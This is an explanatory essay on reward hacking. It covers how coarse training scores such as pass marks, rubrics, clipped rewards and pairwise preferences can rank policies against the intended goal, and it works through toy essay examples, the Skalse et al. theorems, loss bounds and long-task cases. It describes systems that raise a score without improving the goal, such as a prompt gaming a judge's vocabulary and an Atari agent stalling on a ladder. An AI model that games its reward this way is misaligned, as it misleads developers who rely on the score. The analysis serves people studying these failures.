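# How discrete training scores stand in for continuous goals, and when optimising them must depart from the goal

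## What a training score is, and how it becomes discrete

Developers improve AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to raise the score. Often the score can take only a few values. For example, a program marks the answer to a maths problem 1 or 0, a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a judge picks the better of two replies. But the qualities developers want usually come in degrees. An explanation can be more or less clear, and a summary can be more or less faithful to its source. The score is therefore a coarse substitute for a finer quality, and a system may get steadily better at earning it while the quality improves more slowly, stops improving or gets worse. How far the score and the quality can diverge depends on the score, the training method and the system's abilities.

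### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a system has a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule may choose at random, as a language model does when it samples its next word. After the system acts, it receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make actions with high rewards more probable. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training usually attaches a single reward to the complete answer.

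Because the policy is partly random, one reward reveals little about it. Training tries to raise the expected score, which is the average over all the answers the policy might give, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ an answer and $R(y)$ its reward. A common update rule, which Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out in a more general form, changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

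$$(G-v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $G$ is the reward that the answer earned, $v$ is an estimate of what the policy earns on average in that situation, and the last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer more probable. Answers that beat the average become more common and the others rarer. Everything the update "knows" about quality has to come through $G$.

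Suppose a model writes school essays, and each essay has a quality between 0 and 1. That quality is the goal, which is what the designers want, measured on a continuous scale. The score is whatever number training uses in place of the goal. Papers tend to call the goal the "true reward" and the score the "proxy reward". If a marker gives 1 to essays of quality 0.5 or more and 0 to the rest, the score is discrete and 0.5 is its pass mark. Essays of quality 0.55 and 0.95 then tie. An essay of quality 0.3 that gets a 1 anyway, perhaps because the marker mistook length for substance, is a false pass. For a whole policy, the score is the pass rate and the goal is the average quality.

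A long training run produces more essays than teachers can mark, so developers often use a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score outputs. Lambert describes the usual method, which is to train a language model on pairs of answers, labelled with the one people preferred, so that it outputs a number for any new answer. That number is not discrete, but a reward model may give 0.6 and 0.8 to two equally good essays, a fault called oversensitivity. The model that writes the essays may also output a confidence that each will pass. Calibration is how closely these confidences match the results. For example, about 80 percent of the essays given a confidence of 80 percent should pass.

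Optimisation pressure is how far training or selection has moved the system towards a higher score, and optimisation drift is a widening gap between score and goal as the pressure grows. To measure how far the outputs of a trained policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the policy $\pi_0$ it started as, researchers use the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

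This distance is zero when the trained and original policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers the original seldom gave. Many recipes subtract a multiple $\beta$ of it from the expected score, so a large $\beta$ holds the model close to its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that distance is only a rough guide to danger, because a policy can move far in directions where the score stays accurate, or move very little and reach an error in the score near its starting point.

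### Five ways to make a graded goal discrete

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts current reinforcement learning for language models by whether the reward comes from human feedback, answers that a program can verify, or lists of criteria. A graded goal can lose its gradations in several ways as it is turned into a reward.

A pass mark records only whether an outcome met a threshold. In Lambert's textbook example, a thermostat earns +1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise, so 70.1° and 71.9° earn the same score. Pass marks are now mainly used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a standard way to improve reasoning in language models. As *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the reward, a correct solution typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0 or −1, and only final correctness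 counts. This score captures the whole goal if only a correct final answer matters, but it leaves out differences in how sound or readable the reasoning is when those are also part of the goal.

Rounding to a scale keeps more detail. Human annotators often rate answers from 1 to 5, which would sort the essays into five bands. According to Lambert, the most common practice is then to keep only which of the two answers was rated higher. Meta used the size of the difference for Llama 2 (a 5 against a 2 gave a margin of 3), but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin term after seeing diminishing improvements. The extra detail in a finer scale therefore does not always produce a better model.

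Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. This can make a score discrete, though it doesn't always. The standard example comes from agents that learn to play Atari video games. Rewards vary so much in size between games that developers commonly clip them to the range −1 to 1, so that the same training settings can be used for many games. As Hessel and colleagues observe, if all the non-zero rewards in a game are larger than 1, the agent now maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Each of those rewards becomes 1, so the agent prefers two small rewards to one very large one.

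A count of checks passed breaks the goal into yes-or-no questions and adds up the answers. Developers call the list of questions a rubric. It responds to a complaint about pass marks: *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls plain correctness too coarse for many instructions, since an answer may meet some requirements and miss others. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default recipe for open-ended tasks, and *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies them to feedback on student essays. The arithmetic is simple. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns faithfulness to images, a judge model gives each criterion $j$ a mark $s_j$ of 0 or 1, and the rubric reward is

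$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $w_j$ the importance of the criterion. Training then mixes this partial credit with a 0-or-1 reward for the final answer. Ten equally weighted criteria yield eleven possible scores, which looks almost continuous. Each criterion is still a pass mark, however, and an essay whose evidence is barely adequate gets the same tick as one whose evidence is superb.

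A choice between two answers records which one the judge preferred, but not by how much. A judge who prefers an essay of quality 0.95 to one of 0.55 leaves the same record as a judge who prefers 0.56 to 0.55. Reward models are trained to estimate these distances from many such choices. In the usual version, which Lambert describes, the model learns a number $r$ for each answer so that the probability of people choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead use preferences between a model's own answers as the training signal, arguing that comparisons discriminate better than absolute marks. In creative writing, human judges preferred the trained model to the original 70.5 percent of the time. The method also changes the criteria during training,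 so the comparisons may explain only part of this result.

### Lost signal, ties and reversal

Complaints about coarse scores often run together three effects that have different causes and different remedies.

A discrete score can discard information a model needs to learn. If the model writes eight essays and all of them fail, each earns the average score, so $G-v$ is zero (if $v$ is accurate) and the update has no direction, even if one essay nearly passed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, likens a binary reward to a cliff with no gradient to climb and a continuous one to a ramp. Information is also lost above the pass mark, where all answers earn the same reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models drew boxes around objects in photographs, with quality measured as the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one.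 Some models trained on the overlap itself, others on a pass mark of 0.5 or 0.75. When the test required an overlap of only 0.5, all of them succeeded about 78 percent of the time. At thresholds stricter than their own pass mark, the binary versions fell behind, and more attempts per image did not close the gap. The graded and binary versions used different training algorithms, so the comparison is imperfect, but a plateau that persists despite extra attempts is what one would expect if the binary reward lacked the information needed to improve further.

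A pass-or-fail score gives all passing outputs the same value, so nothing in it favours the better of two passing outputs, even with unlimited training and a perfect optimiser. In a toy example from Dymetman, three of five possible outputs are correct, and the starting model gives those three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that always produces the first correct output has an expected score of 1, and so does a policy that keeps all three in their original proportions, at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the second policy, whose KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.7, compared with about 2.3 for the first. Because the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, it would still favour the mixture if the first output were much the best of the three.

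A pass/fail mark carries little information, so learning from it is slow. With a fixed pass mark, it also gives the same score to essays of different quality. A random marker can avoid these ties in the expected score. Suppose the marker passes each essay with a probability equal to its quality. Each mark is still 0 or 1, and learning is still slow, but an essay of quality 0.95 passes more often than one of quality 0.55, so their expected scores differ.

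In a reversal, the score ranks the worse policy higher. A correctly applied pass mark cannot reverse two single essays, since any essay that passes is better than any that fails, but it can reverse two policies. Suppose one policy always writes essays of quality 0.55, and another writes half its essays at 0.95 and half at 0.45. The first has the higher pass rate (1 against 0.5), but the second has the higher average quality (0.70 against 0.55). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score and a goal hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and proves that such pairs are very hard to rule out when policies can act at random.

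A count of checks can also reverse the order of single outcomes. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns one point per room, while a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 points against 1), but is worth less (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth 2 instead, the score would never rank a less valuable cleaning plan above a more valuable one, although it would be just as coarse. Whether a coarse score reverses the order of outcomes therefore depends on which differences it omits and how large they are compared with the ones it keeps.

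### Possible, likely and forced

A score departs from its goal when optimisation raises the score while performance on the goal stays the same or, more seriously, falls. Wahi gives an example of the milder case from a production system. A revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, and the pass rate for one criterion rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

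Claims about departure from the goal vary in strength. Departure is *possible* if some policy available to the system scores higher without serving the goal better. It is *likely* if, for a stated kind of training and task, a large share of runs end up with such a policy. It is *forced* if, under stated conditions, every way of pushing the score high enough leads to such a policy. The following sections use these words only in these senses, because evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

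Calling a score hackable means only that optimising it could make behaviour worse. Skalse and colleagues define hackability without assuming anything about the path that training takes, and they admit that this makes their definitions conservative. Estimating how likely hacking is requires counts. They cite an earlier study in which optimising hand-built scores led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, though researchers had constructed those settings to study the problem. Showing that optimisation must depart from the goal requires more than counts. Wahi warns that reducing a rich objective to one number does not by itself prove that hacking must occur, since a score equal to the goal plus a constant has the wrong values everywhere but still ranks every output correctly. Wahi also cites an analysis of selection among sampled answers in which performance on the goal can, depending on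 conditions, improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline at once, or dip and recover.

The saying people cite most often here is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern of a law that comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the troubled results in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. The conference paper is listed in a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography as the first reference to the law. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had targeted the measures of money that seemed most stably related to incomes, and that the relationships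 then broke down most severely for those measures. He meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. His original wording said that such regularities *tend* to collapse under pressure. That describes what is likely in economies and does not establish which training scores fail or how badly.

Mathematics, experiment and observation each answer a different part of the question. A theorem can prove that departure is possible or unavoidable, and sometimes bound its size, but only for the policies and scores that its assumptions describe. It can't show how often departure happens in real training runs unless someone also shows that those runs fit the assumptions. In a training experiment, researchers can define the goal themselves, vary how coarse the score is while holding the rest of the set-up fixed, and measure both the score and the goal. This can show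 what coarseness causes and how often, in that set-up and up to the optimisation pressure they applied. Observation of systems in use shows that a departure has happened and what its consequences were, but usually without a comparison system trained on a finer score. Observers also need some way to measure the goal. As Wahi says, the true reward is an idealisation, and in practice expert review, independent tests or some other imperfect measure stands in for it, which may have a pass mark of its own.

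## Why a coarse score can rank two policies the wrong way round

Suppose a marker applies a pass mark of 0.5 to essays from two policies. Policy X writes cautious essays, which all have a quality of 0.55. Policy Y attempts a more ambitious argument. It succeeds in four out of five essays, which have a quality of 0.95, and fails in the rest, which have a quality of 0.40.

| Policy | Average score | Average quality |
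|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84 |

The score ranks X above Y, while the goal ranks Y well above X. As in the earlier reversal, the marking is correct but the averages come out in the wrong order. Under this pass mark, raising an essay's quality from 0.40 to 0.55 adds a whole point to its score, while raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 adds nothing. Compared with X, policy Y's quality is 0.15 lower on one essay in five, which lowers its average score by 0.2, and 0.40 higher on the other four, which does not raise its score.

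If X and Y are the only policies the model can learn, optimising the score must depart from the goal, because the pass rate can rise above 0.8 only if the model moves from Y towards X, and moving all the way lowers average quality by 0.29. If the model can also learn to write at quality 0.95 every time, that policy scores 1 as well. Training might then end there, at X, or at a mixture of the two, so departure is possible but not forced.

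The pass mark favours caution in a model that can just clear it, but risk-taking in a model that falls just short. For example, a policy that always writes essays of quality 0.45 never passes. A policy that writes at 0.55 one time in ten and at 0.05 the rest of the time has a pass rate of 0.1, so it scores higher, even though its average quality is only 0.10.

The variation can come from the prompts rather than the model. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has the same averages as Y if it writes at a quality of 0.95 on four-fifths of prompts and 0.40 on the rest.

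### Which scores never reverse the goal

Some scores never produce a reversal, however the policies mix their outcomes. These are the scores that equal the goal up to a positive rescaling and a shift:

$$s(y)=a\,g(y)+b,\qquad a>0$$

An outcome $y$ has quality $g(y)$ and score $s(y)$, and a policy $\pi$ has average quality $J_g(\pi)$ and average score $J_s(\pi)$. If $s(y)=a\,g(y)+b$ for every outcome, with $a>0$, then $J_s(\pi)=a\,J_g(\pi)+b$, so the score and the goal rank every pair of policies the same way.

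No other score agrees with the goal on all mixtures. To see why, take the worst outcome $w$ and the best outcome $b^*$. Any other outcome $y$ lies some fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the worst quality to the best:

$$g(y)=\lambda\, g(b^*)+(1-\lambda)\,g(w)$$

A policy that always produces $y$ therefore ties on the goal with one that produces $b^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $w$ otherwise. If the rankings agree, the two policies must also tie on the score, so $s(y)=\lambda\, s(b^*)+(1-\lambda)\,s(w)$. Since $\lambda$ depends only on the quality of $y$, plotting score against quality gives a straight line, which slopes upwards because the score must rank $b^*$ above $w$. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives this rule as a well-known fact about lotteries (random mixtures of outcomes).

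The same calculation shows which policies the score wrongly ranks below X. On a linear scale from 0 at a quality of 0.40 to 1 at 0.95, a quality of 0.55 would earn 3/11, or about 0.27, but the pass mark gives it 1. So Y and every other policy that writes at 0.95 with a probability between 3/11 and 1, and at 0.40 otherwise, have a higher average quality than X but a lower pass rate. Even with a probability of 0.99, which gives an average quality of about 0.94, the policy still ranks below X.

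A two-valued score is exact for a two-valued goal. If all that matters about an answer is whether it is right, quality has only two levels, so the score is a linear function of quality. Rewards of 1 and 0 work as well as 1 and −1, provided the marker makes no mistakes.

Suppose a pass mark gives two outcomes of unequal quality the same score, and at least one other outcome falls on the other side of the mark. If policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, the score always ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. For example, say essays A and B both pass, A is better than B, and C fails. A policy that always produces A ties with one that always produces B. Adding a small chance of C to the first policy makes it score lower than the second, but if that chance is small enough, its average quality is still higher. Similarly, if the two tied essays both fail, adding a small enough chance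 of a pass to the policy that produces the worse one makes it score higher than the other policy, even though its average quality is still lower.

The rule concerns the shape of the score, so making a score finer helps only if it also brings the score closer to a straight line. A score equal to the square of quality is continuous and ranks individual essays correctly, but it can still rank policies wrongly. It gives X about 0.30, while a policy that writes half its essays at 0.8 and half at 0.2 gets 0.34, although its average quality is lower, at 0.50. The random marker of the previous section gives only 0s and 1s, but each essay's expected score equals its quality, so no reversal can occur.

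### Hackable pairs in tasks with many steps

Skalse and colleagues ask for less than full agreement between score and goal, and they ask for it in tasks where an agent acts many times. They call a score and a goal hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_s(\pi)<J_s(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_g(\pi)>J_g(\pi')$$

Both inequalities are strict, so giving two unequal policies the same score does not count as ranking them the wrong way round. This seems to leave room for a coarse score that ties some unequal policies but never reverses the order of any two.

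Their Theorem 1 shows that there is almost no such room. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. It excludes trivial scores, which give every policy the same value, because they cannot reverse a ranking. If a score and a goal are both non-trivial and are not hackable on such a set, they must rank all its policies in exactly the same order. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. It makes no further assumption about how actions lead from one state to the next.

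The proof rests on visit counts. The visit count of a policy for a state $x$ and an action $a$ is the expected number of times the policy takes $a$ in $x$, with later occasions counting for less:

$$F^\pi(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(x_t=x,\,a_t=a)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, sets how fast the weight of later steps shrinks. If $R(x,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $x$, the total a policy expects to earn is

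$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x,a}R(x,a)\,F^\pi(x,a)$$

This expression is linear in the visit counts, so doubling the visits to one state doubles its contribution, regardless of the visits to other states. The essay writer acts only once, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the different essays, and the straight-line argument above is the one-step case.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. By linearity, policies with the same score lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different scores are parallel. The same is true of the goal. If the score's surfaces cross the goal's at an angle, then next to any point there is a wedge of points with a higher score but a lower goal value. An open set of policies completely fills a small region of this space, so it includes policies in the wedge, which makes the score and goal a hackable pair. To avoid this,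 the two sets of surfaces must coincide. Score and goal then tie exactly the same policies and rank the rest in either the same order or the opposite order. The opposite order is also hackable, so the order must be the same. This result extends to policies outside the open set because any pair of points can be shrunk to fit inside the region, and the surfaces are flat and parallel, so shrinking the pair doesn't change its ranking.

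Skalse and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent on a line that can step left, step right or stay. The goal follows a bell curve over positions, and the score is a step function, high in the middle and low outside, which looks like a natural simplification. From position B, the agent can either stay or move to A or C with equal probability. If A, B and C have goal values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and scores of 0, 1 and 1, then on average moving is better on the goal (0.5 against 0.4) but worse on the score (0.5 against 1). Staying corresponds to policy X and moving to policy Y.

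The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that a competent training run might produce. It covers the set of all policies that score within a fixed margin of the best available score, however small the margin, because that set also contains an open set. It also covers nearly deterministic policies, which take one favoured action in each state with, say, 99 percent probability. In the essay case, X and the policy that always writes at 0.95 both get the highest score, but their quality differs by 0.40.

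*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two averages, which are the directions of change in a policy that raise the score fastest and the goal fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises the score but lowers the goal. However, simple gradient training follows the score's steepest direction, and a small step that way also raises the goal whenever the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. A score and a goal can therefore be a hackable pair at every policy along the way even though every training step improves the goal.

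### Choosing from a short list

The theorem needs policies that can vary continuously, so it does not cover a short list of candidates. The cleaning robot of the previous section, which scores one point per room, has only eight policies if it must either clean a room or leave it. With the attic, bedroom and kitchen worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the score never ranks two of these policies the wrong way round. The least valuable pair of rooms is worth 2.5, more than the best single room, so cleaning more rooms always produces more value. This holds until the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, which is why the score failed when the kitchen was worth 3. Skalse and colleagues explain the intuition that rounding is acceptable as long as everything it ignores adds up to less than any one of the differences it keeps.

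Even when cleaning the kitchen is worth 2, the score can still rank two plans wrongly if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 1 and a value of 2. Always cleaning the attic, and also cleaning the bedroom one time in ten, has a higher score (1.1) but a much lower value (1.15).

Theorem 2 in the same paper generalises the safe case. For any finite list of policies and any goal, there is a non-trivial score that orders the list differently from the goal without reversing any pair. The proof starts with the goal itself as the score and gradually changes it into its negative. By the end every strict ranking has flipped, and each must pass through a tie before it flips. The proof therefore stops at the first tie, where the score rates as equal some policies that the goal ranks differently, but has not yet reversed any pair.

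As published, the theorem requires only that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is too weak. Suppose the list has exactly two policies and the goal ranks the first higher. A score can only agree with the goal's ranking, reverse it, or tie the two policies, which makes the score trivial. The same problem arises for longer lists whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, because the gradual change then turns every ranking into a tie at the same moment. The corrected theorem also requires that the visit counts not lie on one line. The 2026 paper calls the omission a minor oversight, which seems right, since most lists of three or more policies meet the added condition.

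Theorem 3 concerns a narrower kind of score called a simplification, which may turn the goal's strict preferences into ties but must keep all its existing ties. Whether a useful simplification exists depends on how varied the policies are and how many of them are already tied under the goal. Each tie constrains the score. When there are many ties and they involve different kinds of behaviour, the only score that keeps them all and adds a new one is a score that ties every policy.

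Even without such ties, designers can't give the same score to whichever policies they like. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies. Any reward function that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. For one of the orders, a reward function can tie the two worst policies and give the others distinct scores, but no non-trivial reward function can tie the middle two and leave the remaining order intact. Designers who want to treat two behaviours as equally good may therefore find that every reward function that does so also changes how other behaviours are ranked.

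Theorem 2 is relevant to model selection because a developer who picks one of five finished models is choosing from a finite list. But the theorem shows only that a safe coarse score exists for that list. It gives no reason to expect that the pass mark in use is safe, and constructing a safe score by the proof's method requires already knowing the goal.

### Hackable is weaker than hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A score and a goal count as a hackable pair if some behaviour scores low but does well on the goal, even if no training run would ever find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A dishwashing score isn't defective for failing to reward that. Such behaviour does matter if it is simple, because it might turn up early in training, win the developers' confidence,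 and then give way to behaviour that scores higher but does worse on the goal. They suggest either ignoring reversals in which the loss on the goal is below some threshold, or weighting each reversal by the probability that training will encounter it. The second option requires assumptions about training that the theorem doesn't make.

Training on a hackable score can improve a model without the score being hacked. Suppose a model starts by writing essays of quality 0.40, 0.55 and 0.95 equally often, for an average of 0.63, and only the last two kinds pass. If training on the pass mark reinforces both kinds of passing essay equally, the model stops writing failing essays and ends up writing half its essays at 0.55 and half at 0.95, which raises the average to 0.75. The best model would write only 0.95 essays, but training on this score won't lead there because both kinds pass. Quality fell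 in the case of X and Y because the ambitious attempt carried its own risk of failure, so the model could not keep the successes and drop the failures.

Perfectly maximising a two-valued score can produce exactly the policy the designers want, even if the score ranks flawed policies poorly. Skalse and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The one they construct gives 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. This reward function ranks flawed policies poorly because it penalises a trivial slip and a disaster equally. To write it, the designers must already know the right action in every state.

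The paper goes too far in concluding that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Theorem 1 implies that they are almost certainly hackable, if "almost certainly" means that a learned score is very unlikely to match the goal exactly. The claim that they cannot be safely optimized follows only if "safely" means "with a guarantee that no reversal exists". The paper's advice to validate a trained policy before deploying it is sensible on either reading.

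A later definition of reward hacking, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving. It requires the score to correlate with the goal on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For example, average speed goes with shorter commutes when ordinary people drive. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leads to a policy that does worse on the goal than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, comparing the score's best policy with the reference policy, and calls it less strict than the earlier definition.

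The essay example shows the difference. If Y is the base policy, the pass mark correlates perfectly with quality, because Y writes only two kinds of essay and the better kind passes. Optimisation that ends at X is still hacking, because average quality falls from 0.84 to 0.55. If the base policy had an average quality of 0.30, ending at X would be an improvement, and the reversal between X and Y would not matter. High correlation on a model's current outputs evidently does not protect against hacking, because it gives no information about outputs the model does not yet produce.

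### How much a reversal can cost

The theorems so far establish that reversals exist and are silent on their size. A simple bound fills part of the gap. Suppose that the score and the goal differ by at most $e$ on every outcome. Their averages then differ by at most $e$ for every policy. Let $\pi_s$ be the policy with the highest score and $\pi_g$ the policy that is best on the goal:

$$
\begin{aligned}
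J_g(\pi_s) &\ge J_s(\pi_s)-e\\
&\ge J_s(\pi_g)-e\\
&\ge J_g(\pi_g)-2e
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and third lines use the bound on the averages, and the second holds because no policy scores higher than $\pi_s$. So fully optimising the score loses at most $2e$ compared with fully optimising the goal. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same argument for an agent that learns in an approximate copy of its environment and then acts in the real one.

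If a rating scale divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal bands and scores each essay at the midpoint of its band, no essay's value is more than half a band from its score. So $e=1/(2k)$ and the loss is at most $1/k$, which is 0.2 with five bands. Ratings of 1 to 5 lead to the same choices as midpoints, because they are the midpoints rescaled and shifted. A pass mark at 0.5 creates two bands, so the loss is at most 0.5. Policy X falls 0.40 short of always writing at 0.95, which is within this bound. The bound can't be lowered, because if the best available essay is worth 1, a policy that always writes at 0.5 passes every time and loses the full 0.5.

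This comparison is with the best policy available, so the model may still have been better before training than after it. But the same reasoning guarantees that the goal has improved if the score, measured on the goal's own scale, rises by more than $2e$. On a five-band scale, $2e$ is one rating point, so if the average rating rises by more than that, say from 2.6 to 3.7, average quality must have risen too.

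A rise in the pass rate gives that assurance only if it goes from 0 to 100 percent. One policy might fail 99 percent of the time with essays at 0.499 and otherwise write a perfect essay, for an average quality of 0.504. Another might pass 99 percent of the time with essays at exactly 0.5 and otherwise write a worthless one, for an average of 0.495. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the pass rate from 1 to 99 percent but slightly lowers average quality. A real training run is unlikely to look like this, but the example shows how little a pass rate can rule out by itself.

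When the bands are unequal, the position of the pass mark matters too. For a single pass mark, the maximum loss is the width of the wider band, so a strict mark of 0.9 permits a loss of up to 0.9. The actual loss depends on how reliably the model can pass. If it can pass every time, its essays are all worth at least 0.9, and it loses at most 0.1. Now suppose it can either write reliably at 0.89 or take a gamble that yields an essay of 0.90 one time in a hundred and a worthless one otherwise. The gamble has the higher score (0.01 against 0), but choosing it lowers average quality by about 0.88.

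All of these figures assume correct marking. The number $e$ is the largest error on any outcome the model could produce, including outcomes it has never produced. A single false pass can therefore make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose an essay of quality 0.05 passes because it fools the marker, and perfect essays also pass. Whatever number stands for a pass is then wrong by at least 0.475 for one of them. The guarantee weakens to a loss of at most 0.95, and a model that learns to write only that essay reaches it. Designers can calculate the loss from rounding in advance, using the width of the bands. For losses from misjudged outputs, the bound is useful only if someone knows how large the marker's worst error can be. A later section covers the related problem of scores that leave out whole features of the goal.

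### Small errors over long tasks

When an agent acts many times, an error on each step adds up. If the score is wrong by at most $e$ at every step, its total is wrong by at most

$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the part of the bound in Lobel and Parr that concerns rewards. The maximum loss becomes $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With five bands and $\gamma=0.99$ that is 20 points. The most an agent could earn over the same period is 100 points, so relative to the full range the loss is still 0.2. The length of a task does not by itself make a coarse score worse.

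A long task becomes dangerous when the best achievable average is tiny compared with the largest single reward. Marklund and colleagues construct the clearest example. An agent moves among three states. The common state is worth 0, and from there an attempt to move on succeeds with only a small probability $p$ per step. It leads to an intermediate state, which costs 1 for each step spent in it. From there the agent can stay or can move to the goal state, which pays a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, and its average is

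$$\frac{p(M-1)}{1+2p}$$

The worst policy moves to the intermediate state and stays there for ever, at −1 per step.

Let $M$ be 1000 and $p$ be 0.01. The best policy spends 98 percent of its time in the common state and averages about 9.8 per step. Suppose the score is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives 50, a twentieth of the main prize, as credit for being on the way. Staying in that state scores 50 per step, while continuing round the cycle scores only about 10.3, because every visit to the goal state is followed by another long wait. Every policy that maximises the score therefore ends up staying in the intermediate state, which gives the worst possible result, so optimising the score must depart from the goal.

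The error in the intermediate state is 51, about 5 percent of $M$, so the bound $2e$ is 102. The actual loss of 10.8 is consistent with the bound and far below it, but it is more than the 9.8 that the best policy earned. An error that is small relative to the largest reward can therefore be very large relative to what the agent can achieve.

The change is also abrupt. With these numbers, the best available policy scores highest until the credit for the intermediate state reaches about 9.9, and just above that the worst one does. Someone who tested the score with a credit of 9 and found perfect behaviour would have no warning that a credit of 10 makes the worst policy score highest.

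Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for scores that mix reward with value, where the value of a state reflects the rewards an agent can expect after reaching it. They call this conflating means with ends. However small the share of value in the mixture, there are three-state environments of this kind in which the highest-scoring policy gets −1. For a share $\beta$, it is sufficient that the probability $p$ is below $\beta/3$ and $M$ exceeds $9/\beta^2$. With a share of 10 percent, that means $p$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900. Every degree of error is therefore ruinous in some environment, but an error needn't be ruinous in a given one, as the harmless credit of 9 shows.

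The distortion in this example is misplaced credit, which discrete scores can easily produce. A designer might replace the rewards with a yes-or-no check that gives 1 whenever the agent is in the intermediate or goal state, on the theory that both are signs of progress. Staying in the intermediate state would then earn the maximum of 1 per step, while the policy that is best under the true rewards would earn about 0.02. Clipping the true rewards to the range −1 to 1, as developers do for Atari games, causes a milder failure. Each cycle then loses 1 and gains 1, so the best policy averages 0, the same as an agent that never leaves the common state.

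Scores learned from people's choices can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and reasonably favours the one that leaves the agent better placed for the future. The usual method for training a reward model assumes that the person is judging only the rewards within each stretch. If the comparisons are between single moves from the same state and link all the states together, with unlimited data the model learns each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. In the three-state example, this makes the worst policy optimal for every $p$ as long as $M$ is above a modest threshold, which is about 1.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The error comes from learning values instead of rewards, not from the coarseness of individual choices, since enough choices determine the graded numbers precisely. The result depends on a particular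 model of how people choose, and with longer stretches the learned score would be a blend of reward and value.

There is some evidence that the pattern occurs outside constructed examples. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent has to get past a ladder to obtain a key, and completing the level ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game has the two features that make the three-state example so sensitive. The agent can't revisit the rewarding state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a promising state that gives no reward. One game is not enough to tell how common the failure is.

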